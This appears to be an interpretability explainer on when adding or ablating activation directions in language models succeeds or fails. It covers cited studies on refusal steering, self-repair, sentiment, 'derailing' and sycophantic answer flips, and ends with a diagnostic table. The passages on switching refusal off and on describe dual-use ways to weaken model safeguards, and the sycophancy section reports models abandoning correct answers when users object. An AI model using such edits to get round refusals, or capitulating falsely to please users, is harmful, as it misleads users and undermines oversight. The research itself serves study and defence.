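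To look for further directions, the engineers can run the model with the ablation in place, collect replies that are still warm, compute a new mean difference between those and cool replies, and remove that as well. Reusing the old contrast set at the old layer would find nothing, because the first projection has already removed the mean difference there. Some behaviours may need many directions. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) reports that several directions gave comparable control of refusal in one setting, while even five together were not enough in another.

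### Later layers that restore the behaviour

Ablation can also fail because the rest of the model compensates. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might have taught it to compensate for missing parts. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70% of the lost effect, so a component that contributes 10 units to the right answer would seem to contribute only 3 when ablated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same compensation in many later layers of several models, but it was noisy and its size varied between attention heads.

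These results suggest that a backup switches on when part of the model stops working. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, which is that the compensating parts were already opposing the signal before it was removed. They asked four models whether factual statements were true or false and identified one or two neurons in each that carried 53 to 57% of the verdict. They then changed those neurons' values step by step from those on a true statement to those on a matching false one, or the reverse, and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the verdict.

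For 68 of the 81, the contribution followed a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is 1 in the unedited model, 0 when the neurons carry no information about the verdict, and −1 when they have the value for the opposite answer. A backup that switches on would have stayed flat and then risen. In 52 of the 68 components γ was negative, so they opposed the neurons' signal and relaxed as it weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights. One in Gemma contributed −2.1 to the verdict in the unedited model and +3.9 after the researchers had pushed the signal far past the opposite answer.

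If the model compensates for 70% of any change along a direction, adding 10 units has a net effect of 3, and so does removing 10. Compensation alone therefore can't explain why one edit works and the other fails. But researchers can triple α, the coefficient on the added vector, to make up for the loss, while ablation can't be scaled up in the same way because it removes only the component already present.

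The formula also shows how far an ablation may overshoot. If the class means are 9 and 5, setting the coordinate of a typical friendly reply to zero corresponds to λ = −3.5, well outside the range from −1 to 1 in which the straight line held. Ahmad and colleagues edited single neurons and studied only true-or-false answers at one token, so it is unknown whether counterweights behave the same way in long replies.

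Projecting the direction out at every layer stops later layers from adding it back, but not from using other directions. An ablation may also come too late. Shih and colleagues added a task vector at its usual layer, then subtracted it at a later one. The subtraction cancelled the effect if done early but not if done late, presumably because the layers in between had by then used the vector and passed on its influence in another form. Ablating friendliness only near the output could fail for the same reason.

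A model can also recover from steering during a long reply. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic as they generated text. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes stopped mid-reply, wrote that something was wrong and returned to the question, although the steering was still active. This happened in 3.8% of cases and less often in smaller models, so it is probably a minor cause of failed additions. Switching off 26 features that the researchers linked to this behaviour reduced repeated attempts at an answer by 25%.

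### Copies at several token positions

Attention lets a model copy information from one token to another, so an edit at one position may leave copies elsewhere. Tigges and colleagues found that models stored sentiment on emotional words such as "horrible", but also collected it at neutral tokens, including commas and the word "movie", and used the information there to classify reviews. Ablating the sentiment direction removed 76% of above-chance accuracy, and nearly half of that loss came from the commas alone.

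Ablating the sentiment direction only at the emotional words would miss much of the signal, which is also present at other positions. Addition is easier because one strong copy at a position the model uses may be enough. When Tigges and colleagues added negative multiples of the direction at the first layer, continuations of a glowing film review became steadily more negative as the multiples grew in size.

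Models seem to spread a concept more widely in realistic text than in simple examples. In one test, researchers took matching positive and negative reviews and swapped their coordinates along the mean-difference direction at the best single layer. This reversed the model's preference for 82% of reviews written from a template, but only 17% of real ones. Using a direction trained on the outcome of such swaps raised these figures to 100% and 54%.

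### Easy to stop, hard to assemble

Conversely, removing a direction is likely to work where adding it fails when a behaviour has several parts. Suppose the support model must open with a greeting, answer the question and close with a reference number. Removing the direction for any one part is enough to break the format, but adding it doesn't produce the other two parts.

*Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether equally small edits can switch a behaviour off and on. The researchers used harmless questions with two possible answers, A and B. One prompt told the model to answer with a letter, and the other told it to withhold the answer and write only "REFUSE". The prompts had the same number of tokens, so the researchers could copy the activation at any layer and position from one run into the other. A linear probe recovered the correct answer from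 the activations every time, even in the withholding run.

Liu and colleagues first patched only the final position of the prompt, in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Copying activations from the answering run into the withholding run restored the answer. In layers 16 to 26, the correct letter scored higher than the wrong one in every case, a readout of 1.00. The reverse patch gave a readout of 0.50, which they interpret as a failure to restore withholding.

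That number is weaker evidence than it seems, because the unedited withholding run also has a readout of 0.50. There is no reason for the readout to favour the correct letter when the model is about to write "REFUSE", so a perfectly successful reverse patch would give 0.50 too. The written replies are better evidence. At layers 22 and 26, restoring the answer worked in every case, although half of the replies also contained a refusal. Changing a single position in the reverse patch was enough to reduce correct answers to 50% at layer 16, 34% at layer 22 and zero at layer 26, but it never produced a refusal.

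Patching more positions at layer 16 did produce refusals, up to a point:

| Positions copied from the withholding run | Correct answers | Explicit refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 50% | 0% |
| Last two | 17% | 66% |
| Last three | 0% | 84% |
| Last four | 100% | 0% |

The last three positions hold formatting tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. Including a fourth position removed the effect entirely, and Liu and colleagues could not explain why. At layer 22, editing three positions produced only 17% refusals. Editing more positions can therefore help, but it does not always do so. Patching individual attention heads, only the attention outputs, or only the outputs of the other sublayers had no effect in either direction, so the behaviour did not depend on one small component.

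As a control, the researchers replaced the withholding instruction with an order to give the wrong letter. Single-position patches now worked fully in both directions in Qwen, and nearly did in a Llama model. Liu and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry is specific to refusal. But a wrong letter is also a much simpler output than a refusal, and another control suggests that this simplicity explains the result. When the model had to answer in a complete sentence, patches switched the opening letter in both directions, but they reproduced the exact sentence in 100% of cases when switching to the wrong answer and in 17% when switching back to the correct one. It seems any output with several parts can be hard to reassemble.

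Liu and colleagues then replaced patching with steering. They averaged the difference between withholding and answering activations over 256 pairs, and this mean accounted for 84 to 89% of the squared size of the individual differences. Adding half the mean difference at layer 16 reduced correct answers from 100% to zero, but reaching 84% refusals took twice the mean difference. Measuring only the loss of correct answers would therefore have overstated how well the weaker steering produced refusals.

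The gap between removal and addition was wider in two Gemma-4 models, where removing the direction turned every refusal into an answer but adding it produced essentially no refusals. In a Llama model of similar size to the Qwen model, removal worked just as well and addition succeeded at one layer. These results come from artificial prompts with a fixed output format. Liu and colleagues also developed their procedure on Qwen, so some differences between models may be due to that procedure.

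### A direction that reads clearly but does nothing

In two larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the mean difference was again clear, accounting for 72 to 91% of the squared size of the individual differences. But adding or removing it had almost no effect. At the tested strength, the 14-billion-parameter model never switched between answering and refusing.

Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that a clear direction need not control behaviour. That is true, but steering may have failed here because of the layers chosen. If copying the complete activation at a given place has no effect, no direction within it can be expected to have one. In the 32-billion-parameter model, copying the complete activation at the steered layers also did nothing. Copying it at layers 40 to 58 restored the correct letter in the readout every time, but the researchers did not report steering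 there. In the 14-billion-parameter model, copying the complete activation at the final position never changed the written reply.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found a similar gap between the layers where concepts can be detected and those where steering works. In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, a nonlinear probe could detect all five types of factual concept tested. But the concepts were not aligned with the model's output step, which converts activations into scores for words. Steering had no effect in those layers and worked only in late ones. The study measured the probability of particular words, so it doesn't show that steering tone or personality also requires late layers.

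An intervention at a good layer can still fail because the direction is poorly chosen. Of the directions Dang and Ngo tested for last-layer ablation, the one that separated the classes best was the least effective to remove. Patching the complete activation helps to distinguish a poor direction from a poor place to intervene. Engineers should look for a better direction if the patch changes the behaviour and the direction doesn't, and for a better place if neither does.

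### A direction that works both ways

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, by contrast, one direction passed both tests. The behaviour, which the paper calls derailing, was asking a clarifying question instead of carrying out a request. Llama-3.3-70B derailed on 42 of 100 requests involving mildly inappropriate writing, such as a message with the wrong tone for the occasion. The direction was the difference in mean activations between the requests that led to derailing and the rest, taken at layer 40 just before the reply began.

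Adding the direction at layer 40 moved the rate smoothly:

| Strength α | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that derailed | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The typical activation had a length of 12.1, so the strongest pushes were as long as the activation itself, yet the text stayed fluent. Ablation at all 80 layers stopped many replies from derailing and caused very few others to derail. In the first half of the data, derailed replies fell from 21 to 9 of 50, as 14 stopped derailing and 2 started. In the second half, they fell from 23 to 5 of 50, as 18 stopped and none started.

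Ablating a random direction left 19 and 23 derailed replies, close to the original 21 and 23. A random direction is normally a weak control because ablating it removes very little, but here it changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 replies. The edit was therefore large enough to change the text without affecting the behaviour.

With the direction removed, 18% of the replies in the first half still derailed, probably from other causes. About as many derailed with a push of −3. A push of −12 eliminated derailing, presumably by outweighing those other causes.

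The choice between asking and answering may suit this approach because the model can do either without help and largely decides which to do before its first word. The direction only has to make one option more likely. The estimated direction was also stable, with a cosine similarity of 0.82 between the two halves, compared with 0.29 for a ridge probe that separated the requests about equally well. However, this result covers only one behaviour in one model, and each half had a single random direction as its control.

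### When ablation removes only part of a behaviour

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied a form of sycophancy they call a flip, in which a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one after the user objects. They asked eight models factual questions and objected in four ways, such as doubting the answer or citing an expert. Their direction was the mean difference between flips and cases where the model kept its answer to the same question, so it could not simply separate easy questions from hard ones.

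To count as usable, a direction had to distinguish flipped answers from held ones with an AUROC of at least 0.70 on questions not used to estimate it. This threshold was set before any data were collected. The direction was then projected out at every layer in three models.

| Model | AUROC | Flips before ablation | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
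| Llama, 8 billion | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Removing the direction with the highest AUROC reduced flips by about 27% relative to their original rate, and removing the others had no detectable effect. The model kept more of its correct answers rather than evading the question more often. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the quality of a probe, rather than statistical significance, predicts whether removing its direction matters. In the smallest model, for example, the direction separated the cases better than chance, but removing it had no clear effect.

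Three models are too few to establish this. The two Qwen results differ by 2.7 points, with a standard error of about the same size, so the smaller model's direction may have worked just as well. The difference from Llama is more convincing, at 6.2 points with a standard error of about 2.5. But the software used for the ablation made Llama repeat itself in 13% of cases, with or without the edit, and the models differ in much more than AUROC. A fourth model, Qwen with 14 billion parameters, passed the threshold at 0.720, but the researchers had reached their spending limit and did not ablate it. They predict that ablating it would have no effect, and it would be useful to test this.

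Sadeghi and Becker's experiment is also evidence against a fixed threshold, since Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness had an AUROC of only 0.596 and still steered the answers. They used addition, which can work along a direction that ablation shows the model doesn't need. Aamir and Bin Adil did not try adding their direction. If adding it makes Llama flip more often, redundancy would be a good explanation for the failed ablation. If adding it has no effect, the direction or the layer is probably wrong.

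### Diagnosing a split verdict

The table is for engineers who have already compared each edit with the unedited model and with random directions. Where a symptom has several likely causes, the easiest checks come first.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Addition works, ablation doesn't | A coordinate of zero doesn't mean the behaviour is absent | Set the coordinate to the average of replies without the behaviour |
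| Addition works, ablation doesn't | Later layers or other tokens still carry the component | Ablate at every layer and every token |
| Addition works, ablation doesn't | The vector contains parts that the model ignores | Estimate it again from more replies, similar to those the edit should change |
| Addition works, ablation doesn't | Other directions also produce the behaviour | Find a new direction in replies that survive the ablation, and remove both |
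| Ablation works, addition doesn't | The push is too weak | Raise α step by step and check fluency |
| Ablation works, addition doesn't | The behaviour needs several parts or positions | Add at more positions, or patch complete activations at one position and then at several |
| Ablation works, addition doesn't | Ablation merely damages the model | Subtract the same amount along random directions and compare side effects |
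| Addition stops the old behaviour without producing the new one | Stopping takes less strength than assembling | Score the two outcomes separately at each strength |
| Addition works, but so do unrelated directions of equal length | The size of the push matters more than its direction | Reduce the push to the natural gap between the classes |
| The direction reads clearly, but neither edit works | Wrong layer or position, or wrong direction | Patch the complete activation at the same place; if that works, change the direction, otherwise change the place |
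| The effect fades during a long reply | The model recovers as it writes | Score the beginning and end separately, with the edit active at every token |
| Ablation removes only part of the behaviour | Further directions contribute | Remove additional directions one at a time and see whether the remainder shrinks |
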